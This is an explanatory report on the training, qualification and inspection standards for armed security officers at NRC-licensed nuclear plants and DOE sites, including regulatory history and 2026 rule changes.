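# Training and weapons qualification standards for armed nuclear security officers

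## Armed nuclear guards and who sets their standards

Armed security officers guard U.S. nuclear power plants, a few private factories that process weapons-usable uranium or plutonium, and the government sites of the nuclear weapons complex. Most are civilians employed by a private company, either the plant's operator or a contractor. Two federal agencies set the training and qualification standards that officers must meet before standing an armed post. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets them for companies that need a license to run a reactor or handle nuclear fuel, and the Department of Energy (DOE) sets them for the contractors that guard its own sites.

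An attacker might try to damage a reactor or the spent fuel stored beside it to release radioactivity, which the regulations call radiological sabotage, or to steal enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium to build a bomb. Power plants have to defend only against sabotage because, as the NRC explained in *Design Basis Threat* (2007), spent fuel is too large, hot and radioactive to be a good target for theft. Category I fuel facilities, which hold weapons-usable material, must defend against theft as well.

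The main federal rule on power plant security is *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors*, found in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. It requires a plant to be able at all times to detect an intrusion, assess whether the alarm is a real attack, interdict the attackers (get armed officers into their path in time) and neutralize them (stop them, by force if necessary). Sensors and cameras do much of the detecting and assessing, and barriers slow the attackers while officers move, so an officer's shooting score relates to only one part of the defense.

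Some plants may not need their own officers for the last two tasks. CustomsMobile, a website that mirrors federal regulations, carries an alternative NRC rule that lets a plant leave interdiction and neutralization wholly or partly to police or other outside armed responders. The plant's barriers must delay attackers long enough for those responders to arrive.

### Two agencies, two arrangements

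The company that holds a power plant's license is responsible for defending the plant, and the NRC checks its work. The company writes security plans for the NRC to approve, including a training and qualification plan that states how it selects, trains, equips and tests its security staff. It may let people carry out duties in the protection program only if they are trained, equipped and qualified for those duties. NRC representatives can also ask the company to demonstrate that its armed and unarmed staff can do their jobs.

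DOE, by contrast, owns or leases its sites. Contractors run most of them under DOE oversight, and contractors also employ the guards, whom DOE calls its protective force. These officers patrol, staff posts, protect employees, property and classified information, and respond to security incidents (DOE, 2013). A federal regulation sets their medical, fitness and training standards, and DOE adds detail through internal directives called orders. A new order on DOE's whole security program, dated August 5 (DOE, 2026), applies to every part of the department, including the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the semi-autonomous agency that runs the weapons complex.

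When the NRC rewrote its threat rule in 2007, members of the public asked why private employees should guard the plants, and some wanted federal guards or soldiers instead. The NRC replied that it had no power to federalize the guards and that Congress had not chosen to do so. It also opposed the idea because a federal force would create a second class of employee at the plant, with its own chain of command, and both classes would be responsible for reactor safety during an attack. The agency added that private forces had proved "effective and reliable" in exercises. The NRC was assessing a system it regulates, and the public had little means of checking that assessment, partly because of the secrecy around the threat itself.

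### The design basis threat

The design basis threat is the official description of the attackers a nuclear site must be able to defend against. The NRC has had such descriptions in its regulations since 1979. Plants use them to design their defenses, including the training and qualification plans for their guards.

The eCFR's *Purpose and scope* gives the public version, which describes attackers who are well trained, dedicated and willing to kill or be killed. They may come in one group or several, with automatic weapons, explosives and vehicles, and with help from someone who works at the site. It also covers an internal threat, vehicle bombs arriving by land or water, and cyberattack. The wording is nearly identical for sabotage and theft.

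The public regulation omits the size of the attacking force, the exact weapons and the size of the vehicle bombs. The NRC keeps these details in separate documents, which it shows only to people with clearance and a need to know. It cites operational security, and a published headcount would help anyone planning an attack. Keeping the details separate also lets the NRC revise them as intelligence changes without amending the regulation, so long as the new details stay within the scope of the public text.

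DOE publishes less. In *Nuclear Security*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes DOE's design basis threat as a classified document that covers, among other things, the potential size and capabilities of terrorist forces. The September 2001 attacks made the existing version obsolete, and DOE did not issue a new one until May 2003. DOE has posted a single page online for a later version, *Design Basis Threat (DBT) Order Change 1* (2016), and that page states that the order is secret.

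In 2007, several commenters objected that the NRC did not require plants to prepare for as many attackers as the 19 hijackers of September 11. The NRC disagreed and outlined how it had set the number. Its staff had studied the size of terrorist groups across hundreds of attacks over several years, including the few very large ones, and had looked separately at attacks on protected sites and at terrorist training manuals. Law enforcement and intelligence agencies took part. The method sounds reasonable, but outsiders cannot tell how cautiously the agency applied it because the resulting number is not public.

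There was sharper disagreement over the limit of the threat that guards must be prepared to face. The NRC sets it at the largest adversary that a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend against. This excludes attacks from the air, because active protection against them would require military weapons. It also excludes attacks by an "enemy of the state", which a 1967 rule had already excluded amid fears that Cuba might strike reactors in Florida. Some commenters suspected that the NRC was using the word "reasonably" to hide concerns about cost. The NRC answered that the law forbids it to consider cost when deciding what counts as adequate protection, though it may do so when working out the details of how a site complies. It wrote that it had based the limit on threat assessments, its own experience and the legal restrictions on what private guards may carry. Guards generally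 had access only to weapons that civilians could own, although Congress had voted in 2005 to let the NRC authorize heavier ones.

That reply addresses the charge about money, but it also means that the design basis threat has a limit, which depends partly on what the defenders can lawfully do as well as on what attackers might bring. The NRC wrote that it did not intend this threat to be a worst case, and that it expected guards facing a stronger enemy to keep responding with "a graded reduction in effectiveness". So even a guard force that meets every requirement has been measured against an opponent of a particular strength, which the public does not know.

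### Training, qualification, readiness and force effectiveness

Training is what an employer teaches an officer. Qualification is the recorded finding that the officer has passed the tests required for a particular duty, and requalification repeats the process at a set interval. Readiness is whether the officer can perform that duty today. Force effectiveness is whether the team, with its equipment and plan, would stop an attack.

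These are easy to confuse because the first two, training and qualification, leave paperwork and the others mostly don't. An officer at a power plant might finish her course in January, pass her rifle test in March, and arrive for a night shift in September after two days awake with a sick child. Her file would correctly show that she is trained and qualified, but she should not be on post that night because she hasn't slept.

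The NRC's current fitness-for-duty requirements, which NRC (2026) summarizes in a pending proposal, say that an employer must act immediately to keep anyone who appears impaired, from any cause, away from the duties the fitness-for-duty program covers. The rule's weakness is that it relies on a supervisor or colleague noticing the impairment, and a tired person can look fine for the first hour of a shift.

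Official usage is looser than these definitions. DOE uses the term "physical readiness" for fitness standards that its officers meet in scheduled tests, which makes them a form of qualification. Auditors have also applied "readiness" to whole forces. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2005) found that protective forces at five DOE sites with weapons-grade material generally met the department's key "readiness requirements". Such a finding establishes compliance with requirements, but not how any particular officer would have performed in an attack or whether the force would have won.

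A force's effectiveness has to be assessed separately from its members' skills, because capable people can still fail as a group if they have not practiced together or if their plan is poor. In addition to individual training and qualification, the eCFR text of the power plant rule requires a performance evaluation program to assess how effectively armed responders and other armed officers can carry out the site's protective strategy.

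### How the rules developed

The NRC's framework for guard training dates from August 23, 1978, when the agency published a rule requiring power reactors, and certain other sites and shippers, to write a training and qualification plan. According to the history in the NRC's *Standard Review Plan for Training and Qualifications Plans for Security Personnel*, a 2000 guide for officials who review such plans, the rule came with a new appendix to the regulations, Appendix B, which set criteria for hiring, training, equipment and marksmanship. Guards had to qualify with their weapons in daylight, but at night they only had to fire them for familiarization, with no minimum score.

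Over the next two decades, the requirements grew stricter at the fuel factories but hardly changed at the power plants. The standards that guards had to meet depended far more on the kind of material at a site than on who owned it. In 1988 the NRC decided that Category I facilities should stay comparable with similar DOE sites. It required them to form tactical response teams, qualify all their guards for night firing and hold exercises that included force-on-force drills (simulated attacks by a mock adversary). It added new daytime shooting courses in 1993 and an annual physical performance test in 1994. The NRC put none of this into Appendix B, because that appendix also covered power reactors, and in 2000 its text was still essentially that of 1978.

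After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC issued orders directly to its licensees because rulemaking would have taken longer. NRC (2009) lists four of these orders. The first, in February 2002, imposed interim security measures. The second, in January 2003, tightened the vetting of people with access to the plants. The agency issued the other two on April 29, 2003, one revising the design basis threat and one setting new training and qualification requirements for security staff. The content of the training order is protected information, so the public record does not show how much standards rose. Plants rewrote their plans, and the NRC finished approving them on October 29, 2004.

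The power reactor rule of 2009 put requirements similar to those orders into the ordinary regulations, which the NRC acknowledged had gone without significant revision for nearly 30 years. The rule took effect that May, and operating plants had until March 31, 2010 to comply. It raised guards' minimum scores on required tests and set standards for trainers, the armorers who maintain the weapons, the controllers who run drills, and others who had previously faced few or none. The agency did not make plants resubmit their training plans for approval first, reasoning that it had reviewed them all in 2004 and that most of the new requirements were substantially similar to those in the orders, which plants were already following.

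DOE's regulation has a separate history. The 1984 version remained in force until a 2013 revision took effect on March 10, 2014. In the revision, DOE argued that the guard's job had changed because its sites had come to rely on better weapons and detection systems, hardened positions, armored vehicles and barriers. It wanted to keep mature, experienced officers who could use them, and it believed the old fitness testing caused injuries and took time away from more useful training. The department also had to bring its medical standards into line with disability law. During final internal approval, the NNSA, which is part of DOE, added a sentence preserving its freedom to set tougher fitness requirements for armed officers.

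The current rewrite of the NRC's rules began on May 23, 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14300. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), directs a "wholesale revision" of the agency's regulations on the grounds that the NRC guards against the most remote risks at too high a cost. The one clause that bears on guards, section 5(g), requires the NRC to revise its reactor security requirements "to reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". The order does not call for any revision of DOE's standards for its own protective forces.

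The order required proposed rules within nine months and final rules within eighteen, or by late February and late November 2026. The NRC missed the first deadline for its security rule, publishing a proposal to move toward performance-based standards in June 2026, with comments due by July 27. The agency completed its first major change to reactor regulations under the order only in October, and that change concerned the licensing of reactor designs, according to *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026). No final security rule appears to have come out by early December 2026, so the 2009 framework, with its later amendments, still governs the officers at operating plants.

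## The training and qualification plan at NRC-licensed plants

At a U.S. nuclear power plant, an officer is legally qualified for a duty once she meets the requirements for it in Appendix B to the NRC's security regulations and in the plant's training and qualification plan. Only the NRC can authorize an exception.

Under Appendix B, which FindLaw reproduces in full, power reactors follow only Section VI. The other companies it covers, including fuel facilities, follow only Sections I through V, where much of the wording still dates from 1978.

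### From the security plan to a signature

Under Section VI, the company starts with its security plans, which set out how the site will defend itself and what each officer has to do. For each duty, it works out the knowledge and skills an officer needs and lists them in the training plan. It then trains and tests the officer. A qualified instructor records the result, and a security supervisor attests to it.

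NRC's *Security Training* (2024), the procedure that inspectors followed until July 2026, gives an example. If a plant's security plans equipped every armed responder with a gas mask, an inspector would check a sample of responders' files for proof that each had trained and qualified with the mask.

Because qualification depends on assigned duties, an officer may be qualified to search vehicles at the gate but not to respond to an attack. The rule also applies to people outside the guard force. For example, a warehouse worker who searches incoming deliveries as a security task must qualify for that task.

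The chain also depends heavily on the plans at its start. If they leave out a necessary task, officers won't train for it, but the officers' files will still be complete.

A company can make some changes to its approved training plan without asking the NRC first. Inspectors later check that those changes have not made the plan less effective, according to the NRC's *Basis Document for Security Cornerstone of the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), which explains the reasons for the agency's security inspections.

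### How a plant decides what to teach

The regulation gives companies considerable freedom to determine what officers need to learn. *Training and Qualification of Security Personnel at Nuclear Power Reactor Facilities* (2009), usually known as Regulatory Guide 5.75, gives the NRC's advice on doing so. Companies may instead use other methods that satisfy the regulations. The NRC has drafted a revision, but the 2009 version is still current.

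The guide describes a general method called the systematic approach to training, using an example from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry safety organization. It has five stages:

1. **Analysis.** Trainers list the tasks in a job and rate them. Tasks that are both difficult and important go into the training program, and trainers work out exactly how a competent person performs each one.
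2. **Design.** They write objectives that specify what the trainee must do, when, and how well. They also write the tests.
3. **Development.** They prepare lessons, try them on a group of trainees and revise them.
4. **Implementation.** Instructors teach the course, and the company evaluates both trainees and instructors.
5. **Evaluation.** The company watches how people perform on the job, and how the plant and its procedures change, and then updates the training.

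This is a sensible way to keep a course tied to real work, but the last stage is harder for guards than for most nuclear workers. A maintenance technician uses her training every week, so her supervisor soon finds out what the course left out. An armed responder's most important duty is responding to an attack, but she may never face one in her career. The company has to look for gaps in that training through drills and exercises, which are less informative when they are unrealistic.

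### From hiring to a first armed post

Applicants for armed security jobs at NRC-licensed plants must be at least 21 years old. They must also have a high school diploma or have passed an equivalent exam that measures basic mathematics, language and reasoning. The minimum age for unarmed staff is 18.

A felony conviction disqualifies an applicant if it reflects on her reliability, which leaves the company some room for judgment. An applicant for an armed position must also be legally able to possess a gun under state and federal law. Federal law generally bars people with felony convictions from possessing guns, so this second condition will usually be the stricter one. To check her record, the company relies on the background investigation it already conducts on anyone who will enter the plant without an escort.

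Some plants have a special federal authority, called preemption, that allows guards to have certain weapons despite state or local restrictions. In 2024 the NRC listed four such sites: Diablo Canyon in California, and FitzPatrick, Nine Mile Point and Ginna in New York. Officers there also need an FBI check of their fingerprints and of the national database used for gun purchases, repeated at least every five years.

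A licensed psychologist or psychiatrist, or a physician with suitable training, must next determine that the applicant has no emotional instability that would interfere with her duties. Section VI sets no separate interval for repeating this assessment. The NRC notes in its basis document that, after she starts work, other NRC rules require the plant to watch its staff for worrying changes in behavior. She must also pass medical and fitness tests before she can take an armed post.

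Section VI specifies only one length of training, a minimum of 40 hours on the job for people who will carry out the site's contingency plan (its plan for responding to an attack or other security emergency). They include armed responders, response team leaders, alarm station operators and other armed officers with a part in the defense.

In a minimum of 40 hours, the trainee has to practice at least 13 topics, including the use of force, tactical movement, cover, communications, and command and control. An even split of 40 hours would give her about three hours on each. She also has to demonstrate that she can apply what she has learned, so a company should keep a slow learner in training until she can, even if she has already completed the minimum hours.

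An officer does not have to repeat the 40 hours of on-the-job training with each promotion. The NRC told inspectors that an officer promoted to response team leader should get some additional on-the-job training, but that the company decides how much. This makes sense for skills the officer already has, but a new team leader, whose decisions affect everyone on the team, could start with far fewer than 40 hours of practice leading a team.

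Before she takes up her duties, she sits a written exam and has to score at least 80 percent. Part of it tests whether she can recognize signs that someone has tampered with safety or security equipment. As an armed officer she will also take a written exam every year, with the same pass mark. The NRC expects the annual exam to cover at least nine topics:

- how security staff support the safe operation of the plant
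- deadly force, including when to escalate and de-escalate
- the protection of sensitive security information
- the legal authority of private guards
- who may arrest or detain people
- searches and the seizure of property
- the response of outside police
- the tactics and force that attackers might use
- how the response force deploys, moves, withdraws and supports its members with fire

Section VI sets a pass mark for the whole exam but not for each topic. If a plant gave the nine topics equal weight, an officer could get every question on deadly force wrong and still score 89 percent. A plant can prevent this by setting stricter rules in its own plan, and officers also get separate instruction on deadly force. But an exam score alone is weak evidence that an officer knows any particular topic.

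The hands-on tests are more informative. An officer must perform the required tasks in front of an evaluator, and Section VI requires the company's program to resemble real working conditions as closely as practicable. The NRC also expects officers to perform certain critical tasks every year, regardless of the company's own training analysis. Officers take shooting tests as well.

The instructor documents that the officer has qualified, and the supervisor attests to it. Both normally work for the plant or its security contractor, which needs enough qualified officers to fill every shift, so they have some incentive to be lenient. Section VI does not require an outside examiner for the officer's exam or hands-on tests, although firearms instructors need certification from a recognized state or national body.

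The company must keep an officer's initial qualification record until three years after she leaves. It must keep each annual renewal record for three years after the next one replaces it, and the data from her suitability, physical and psychological tests for three years after it obtains them. After ten years in the job, her file might therefore contain her initial qualification and about four years of annual renewals, but not the results of the psychological assessment she took when she was hired.

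### Up to 18 months between annual tests

An armed officer must requalify at least annually, but Section VI lets the company complete each item up to three months before or after its scheduled date. The next scheduled date is 12 months after the previous one, regardless of when the officer took the test.

Suppose her written exam is due every June 15:

| Exam | Due date | Date she takes it | Time since her last exam |
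|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | June 15, 2027 | March 15, 2027 | |
| 2028 | June 15, 2028 | September 15, 2028 | 18 months |
| 2029 | June 15, 2029 | March 15, 2029 | 6 months |

She has complied with the rule throughout, even though she went a year and a half without an exam. The long gap can't happen twice in a row, because if she takes one exam as late as possible, she must take the next within 12 months.

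The fixed due date keeps delays from accumulating. If each due date were instead set from the day of the previous test, a plant that always ran three months late would test its officers every 15 months, or four times in five years. Under the rule, it still has to test them five times.

Officers must practice at the shooting range every four months, but each session can take place up to five weeks before or after its due date. An officer whose sessions are due on January 15 and May 15 could go on December 11 and then not again until June 19, a little over six months later.

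Some flexibility is hard to avoid, because officers get sick and a plant cannot leave posts empty while everyone takes an exam. But with this flexibility, a supervisor can conclude less from a file marked "current", because the officer may have passed last week or 17 months ago. The same three-month window applies to all annual requirements, including written knowledge and physical skills, although people may forget some faster than others.

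### Different rules at fuel facilities

Sections I through V cover fuel facilities, shipments of nuclear material and other licensees that need trained security staff. They differ from Section VI in what they specify and what they leave to the company:

| | Section VI: power reactors | Sections I–V: other licensees |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and skills | Areas that the plant identifies in its own plan | A list of 100 areas that the company must consider |
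| On-the-job training | At least 40 hours for contingency duties | No set number of hours |
| Written exam | 80 percent to pass; annual for armed staff | No set exam or score |
| Requalification | Every 12 months, up to three months early or late | At least every 12 months |
| Sign-off | Instructor records, supervisor attests | Supervisor attests |

The list of 100 areas is less demanding than it looks. About a third concern shipments, such as convoy techniques and checking seals, and do not apply to a guard who stays at one site. Others are very broad ("use of weapons") or very specific, such as the response to strikes and demonstrations. A company must consider every area when it writes its plan, but the NRC sets no depth or test for any of them in the list. Section VI drops the list and adds tests with minimum scores, which give inspectors a clearer standard to check against.

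The older sections require requalification at least every 12 months and contain no three-month window, so the 18-month gap possible at a power plant would be a violation at a fuel facility.

Category I facilities, which hold weapons-usable material, must also follow rules outside Appendix B. Section 73.46 of the regulations requires them to maintain a tactical response team, whose members may have other duties only if they can still respond immediately. Team members receive more training than other armed guards. According to the NRC's 2000 guide for reviewing these facilities' plans, each member carries a 9mm semiautomatic pistol. All but one also carry a shotgun or a semiautomatic rifle, and the remaining member carries a rifle of at least .30 caliber.

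Appendix H of the regulations sets the day and night shooting tests at these facilities. Team members, armed response personnel and guards must pass them with their assigned weapons at least every 12 months.

A Category I facility may include its training plan in its main security plan instead of writing a separate one, an option it has had since 1979. The NRC's reviewers discuss drafts with the company until they reach an acceptable version, review the final submission formally, and then attach a condition to the facility's license that makes the commitments binding. The guide dates from before September 2001, so it does not reflect requirements the agency later imposed by order.

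The two kinds of site differ most clearly in their rules for tactical response teams. A power plant's owner decides how to organize its armed responders through its protective strategy, while the NRC requires a Category I facility to have a dedicated team and specifies how its members must be armed, giving inspectors definite requirements to check.

### How inspectors check training

Until July 2026, the NRC inspected training at each power plant every two years under a dedicated procedure, 71130.07. A normal inspection covered 25 requirements in about 27.5 hours. At a minimum, inspectors had to cover 14 core requirements, which took about 20 hours.

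Inspectors spent much of their effort checking files, sampling the records of new hires, officers returning from long absences such as illness or military deployment, and other workers with security tasks. They also interviewed officers, preferably at their posts, and watched some of them shoot. The NRC told inspectors to choose people with a range of ability, including marginal shooters, so that a plant could not show them only its best. The procedure gave 20 percent of the shift as the minimum number of people to watch in one passage and as the maximum in another, with the example of five officers from a shift of about 25.

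An inspection like this can catch an officer who stood post without passing her exam, or a plant that ran an easier shooting course than its plan specifies. It is less reliable for checking whether officers remember their training, since the inspectors could interview or watch only a small share of them.

In February 2026, the NRC's senior staff official proposed replacing the training inspection procedure as part of a wider cut in inspections. King (2026), in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*, argued that the existing program concentrated on compliance with separate requirements and should focus more on how plants perform in the areas that matter most for security. The five-member Commission that heads the agency agreed. Safford (2026), in *Staff Requirements*, recorded its April 2 decision to replace eight of the eleven security inspection procedures,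 including the one for training, with two new ones.

NRC's *Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), in force since July 1, makes training part of a broader annual inspection called Security Performance, numbered 71130.16. On July 21, NRC's *Change Notice 26-034* (2026) marked the old training procedure as reference only. Neither document changed Appendix B, so officers still have to meet the same requirements.

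It is unclear whether inspectors now spend more or less time on training. King's figures imply that the eight old procedures took about 116 hours a year at each site, including about 14 for training. The two new ones take 80. Inspectors stationed at the plant spend 16 of those hours observing daily security operations, and visiting specialists spend the other 64 on training and seven other areas. An even split would give training eight hours a year. But the NRC's regional offices can choose what to focus on at each plant, so training might get much more time at a plant where it is weak.

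King acknowledged that this flexibility could mean some areas are not regularly inspected. Industry representatives generally supported merging the procedures but worried that too much flexibility would make inspections hard to prepare for. That could be an advantage for security, since inspectors learn more about a plant's normal standard of training when its staff have not had months to prepare the files.

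Outsiders will find it harder to judge the new system. The old training procedure had been public since 2018, but NRC's *Inspection Procedures*, the agency's online index, marks its replacement as official use only. The nearest public equivalent is NRC's *Security Training* (2025), which covers plants under construction or returning to service and contains nearly the same checks of files, exams and shooting.

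The public sees little of the inspection results. The NRC's website shows whether an inspection produced a security finding and whether that finding was rated "green", the lowest level of significance, or higher. It does not describe the problem, so a reader cannot tell whether it was a lapse in officer training or a faulty fence alarm.

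## Training of DOE protective forces and special response teams

DOE assigns armed officers to standard categories that determine what they have to learn. A power plant's owner, by contrast, largely decides how to divide the work among its armed officers. DOE's categories come from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical, Physical Readiness, Training, and Access Authorization Standards for Protective Force Personnel* (2013), usually called Part 1046, which covers the contractor guard forces at all DOE sites, including the NNSA's weapons sites.

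### Officer categories

Part 1046 has one unarmed category, the security officer (SO), and four kinds of armed security police officer (SPO). The most specialized SPOs belong to a special response team (SRT). The Department of Energy's *Protection Program Operations* (2016), an order that is no longer in force, gave each kind of SPO a grade:

| Category in Part 1046 | Grade in the 2016 order | Main duty |
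|---|---|---|
| Security officer | SO | Controls access, patrols, escorts visitors and reports alarms, without a gun or the power to arrest |
| SPO, fixed post | SPO FP | Carries a gun and can make arrests, but has no planned duty to respond away from the post |
| SPO, basic readiness | SPO I | Moves on foot or by vehicle to respond to alarms and attacks |
| SPO, advanced readiness | SPO II | Staffs posts that require extensive tactical movement on foot |
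| SRT member | SPO III | Retakes places or material that attackers have seized, as part of a team |

Federal law lets SPOs, but not SOs, carry firearms and make arrests without a warrant for certain offenses. The armed categories differ mainly in how the site expects officers to move. An SPO on a fixed post at a vehicle gate must be able to fight armed attackers there, but the site's plan cannot rely on her to leave the gate and defend another building, as it can with a basic-readiness officer.

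The basic and advanced readiness categories are similar. Officers in both may have to help recapture or recover material, and the main difference is that advanced officers have to cover more ground on foot.

These limits apply to planned assignments. In a national security emergency, the commander at the scene may use any available member of the protective force, so a fixed-post officer could be sent far from her post to do something she hasn't practiced.

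The 2016 order also let officers move between categories during their careers, mostly to less demanding ones. New officers started at the site's highest medical and fitness standard. Those who could no longer meet it could apply for less strenuous posts, and eventually for unarmed work. This kept experienced people in the force if the site had enough of those posts.

### Requirements of section 1046.17

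Section 1046.17 of the regulation sets the training standards. Each year, the contractor must review the tasks essential to the site's mission. It uses these tasks to prepare either a job analysis or a "mission essential task list" for each position. It then bases a course on the list and tests whether officers can perform the tasks.

If a site's plan has an officer drive an armored vehicle to a building after an alarm, her task list should include driving the vehicle, using its equipment and communicating from inside it. DOE has generic task lists for common jobs, but a site must write its own for unusual ones, such as dog handler or pilot. As with the NRC's training plans, officers are unlikely to practice a task that the planners overlooked.

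The federal official who oversees the site's protective force must review and approve the training program every year. This is stricter than the rule for power plants, which can change parts of an approved plan on their own. But section 1046.17 has no equivalent of the NRC's 40 hours of on-the-job training or its 80 percent pass mark on a written exam. Two DOE sites could give their officers very different amounts of training and both comply, as long as their federal overseers approved.

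A new security police officer (SPO) must complete DOE's basic SPO course and then training specific to her site. She must also meet the training requirements for security officers. After that she takes an annual refresher course, which the regulation calls maintenance training. If she falls below the minimum level of competency, the contractor must give her remedial training tailored to her weaknesses. If she still cannot demonstrate competency, she loses her SPO status.

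Armed supervisors must qualify as security police officers and complete a supervisor's course. The regulation also requires exercises that assess individuals, leaders and whole groups, but each site proposes their type and frequency for its federal overseer to approve.

DOE contractors must keep an officer's training records until at least a year after she leaves the force, a stricter retention requirement than the NRC's. An auditor should therefore be able to see a long-serving officer's whole training history, which may not be possible at an NRC-regulated power plant.

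The Secretary of Energy, the Deputy Secretary or, at NNSA sites, the NNSA Administrator must approve each exemption from section 1046.17, and DOE must document that the exemption will not endanger life, property or national security.

### The orders and what changed in 2026

Department of Energy (DOE) orders bind a contractor once DOE writes them into the contract. DOE replaced its *Protective Force Program Manual* (2000) with *DOE M 470.4-3, Protective Force* (2005). In 2011 it moved the requirements from a later version of that manual into an order, *DOE O 473.3, Protection Program Operations*, which it replaced in 2016.

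The Department of Energy's last order devoted to guard forces was *DOE O 473.2A, Protective Force Operations* (2021). It replaced the protective force sections of the 2016 order and canceled a separate statement of DOE's "Tactical Doctrine" for fighting at its most sensitive sites. Canceling that document did not necessarily change how the sites planned to fight.

On August 5, 2026, the Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), DOE O 470.7, canceled Order 473.2A and seven other security directives. But the old requirements still bind each contractor until DOE formally changes its contract, so two sites can be under different training rules at the same time.

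The contract for Fermilab, a physics laboratory in Illinois, replaced 473.2A with 470.7 on August 18, less than two weeks after the new order's approval. Fermilab is not a weapons site, so its contract is weak evidence of how fast the sites with the largest guard forces are switching.

The 2016 order had about 120 pages on contractor forces, including annexes on subjects such as helicopters and dogs, but the new order, 470.7, covers protective force operations in under two pages. It requires contractors to keep standardized training and qualification requirements, follow Part 1046, and ensure that officers can respond within times set for their site. It does not name any guard course, mention SRTs, or set an interval for guard training or exercises.

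DOE wrote that it wanted to replace "prescriptive, one-size-fits-all methods" and match security spending to risk. That could work well at a site with good analysts and a demanding federal overseer, but where a site has neither, the order now gives inspectors fewer specific requirements to cite. Local DOE managers can also approve alternative ways of meeting the order, but not the regulation. Part 1046 therefore matters more now than it did before August.

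The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), published on May 29, separately proposes that Part 1046 expire five years after the expiry provision takes effect unless the department extends it, for up to five years at a time. Most other regulations on DOE's list would get one year. DOE proposed a longer period for Part 1046 and six others because they affect its ability to protect its people, sites, materials and information.

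DOE had also issued the same provisions as a direct final rule, which would have taken effect on July 13. It withdrew that rule after receiving objections, according to *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), an article by the law firm Foley & Lardner. The proposal was still pending, and the firm noted that DOE had announced no timeline for a final version. For now, Part 1046 has no expiry date.

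### Courses and instructors

The National Training Center is DOE's school for security staff. Under Part 1046, a site must base its job analyses on criteria that the center publishes or on its own documented task lists. The center's role was larger under the Department of Energy's 2016 order, which named the courses for each grade:

- Fixed-post officers took Basic Security Police Officer Training.
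- SPO Is took either that course or a more tactical one, Tactical Response Force I.
- SPO IIs took Tactical Response Force I.
- SPO IIIs also had to complete Tactical Response Force II.

Training for an SPO II included small-unit tactics in daylight and low light, force-on-force exercises, and fighting in built-up areas. Depending on the site, officers might also learn to operate armored vehicles or use night vision equipment.

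The 2021 order replaced the entry course, Basic Security Police Officer Training, with Tactical Response Force-100, according to *Office of Security Policy Update* (Hojnacke, 2023), a presentation by DOE's director of security policy. The new name suggests more emphasis on tactics, but the slides include no syllabus, so the training may have changed less than the name implies.

The contractor teaches officers their site's layout, protection strategy and equipment locally, because general courses cannot cover them. This training is based on the site's task lists.

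Under the 2016 order, officers could skip parts of the annual refresher by showing that they already had the skill, but not firearms, fitness, the use of force, team tactics or several other subjects. This was sensible, because an officer who can already write a good incident report gains little from another lesson, but if she skips team practice, her colleagues lose practice too.

The order also had rules for officers returning after time away:

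| Time out of active SPO status | Training before return |
|---|---|
| Less than 6 months | No repeat of the basic course, subject to an individual assessment |
| 6 to 12 months | Refresher training, chosen after an instructor assessed her skills |
| More than 12 months | A modified basic course and site-specific training, with an exception for active military duty |

In every case, her qualifications had to be current before she returned to full duty.

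Instructors had to complete the center's basic instructor course or a center-approved equivalent, and the contractor had to evaluate their competence at least every 36 months. Firearms instructors took an additional course at the center, had annual refresher training and recertified at least every three years. Those who taught SPO IIs and IIIs also needed certification in advanced weapons. A Department of Energy briefing on the draft 2021 order listed clearer wording on instructor recertification among the order's changes.

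As at power plants, the employer's own staff do much of the teaching and testing. An instructor's certificate from a central school is some evidence that she knows the right standard, but it can't show that she applied it when a colleague was about to fail.

DOE's 2026 order does not repeat these rules for guard instructors. Part 1046 still requires instructors to complete basic and refresher training "as required by DOE", but DOE's requirements are now less specific at sites that have switched to the 2026 order. The National Training Center may still set its own conditions for certifying instructors.

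### The 2013 change of doctrine

Much of this training reflects a change in how DOE expected its officers to fight. In the 1980s and 1990s, DOE relied more on officers who could run to intercept an intruder. According to DOE's 2012 proposal to revise Part 1046, its policy had been moving away from this since 1993, so the 2013 revision followed a shift that was already well under way.

By then, DOE expected attackers to have to fight through a "pre-positioned, layered defense". Officers would already be in hardened positions between the attackers and the nuclear material, with barriers to control the attackers' approach. An officer with a powerful weapon and good cover doesn't need to be especially fast, but she needs to operate the weapon and the detection and tracking systems well under stress.

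The 2013 rule put more emphasis on firearms training and allowed wider use of simulators, which DOE expected to save money and leave more time for training. It adopted mission essential task lists from the military so that officers would spend their time on the tasks their site's defense depended on. It also created the fixed-post category, which helped sites keep experienced officers.

In return, sites gave up some flexibility. A site with more officers on fixed posts depends more on having those posts in the right places. DOE wrote that repeated analysis and testing since September 2001 had informed the new approach, but the public cannot check this.

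### Selection and training of special response teams

A special response team handles incidents that the rest of the protective force is not equipped or trained to resolve. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, its main tasks are recapture (retaking a place or material that attackers control) and the pursuit and recovery of material they have taken. Either task may require an assault on armed people. The team also reinforces denial (keeping attackers away from the material).

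Under the 2016 order, SRT members came from qualified SPO IIs, who could volunteer or be chosen. Each site had to put its selection criteria in writing, including how many times an unsuccessful candidate could reapply, and have a federal official approve them.

Part 1046 requires new special response team (SRT) members to pass a DOE-approved qualification course before starting SRT duties. They then train for the particular targets, threats and weaknesses at their site. Members who move to another DOE site may not have to repeat the course, depending on an assessment of their skills, but they still have to train for the new site.

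Each member of a special response team (SRT) must be trained every year in each area on the site's SRT task list, over at least two sessions. Other security police officers take an annual course that has no rule about spacing. Spacing out the sessions makes sense because team skills fade, but two a year is a low minimum for a team that might have to storm a building.

The 2016 order required each SRT shift at sites that followed the Tactical Doctrine to hold tactical exercises at least twice a month. DOE's 2026 order sets no such minimum. A site can keep its old schedule, and many probably will, but once its contract changes, the frequency depends on the site's own analysis and its federal overseer.

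Some SRT members had additional specialties under the 2016 order. Precision riflemen and their observers practiced every quarter, both with and without live ammunition. Members who used explosives to open barriers had to recertify every year.

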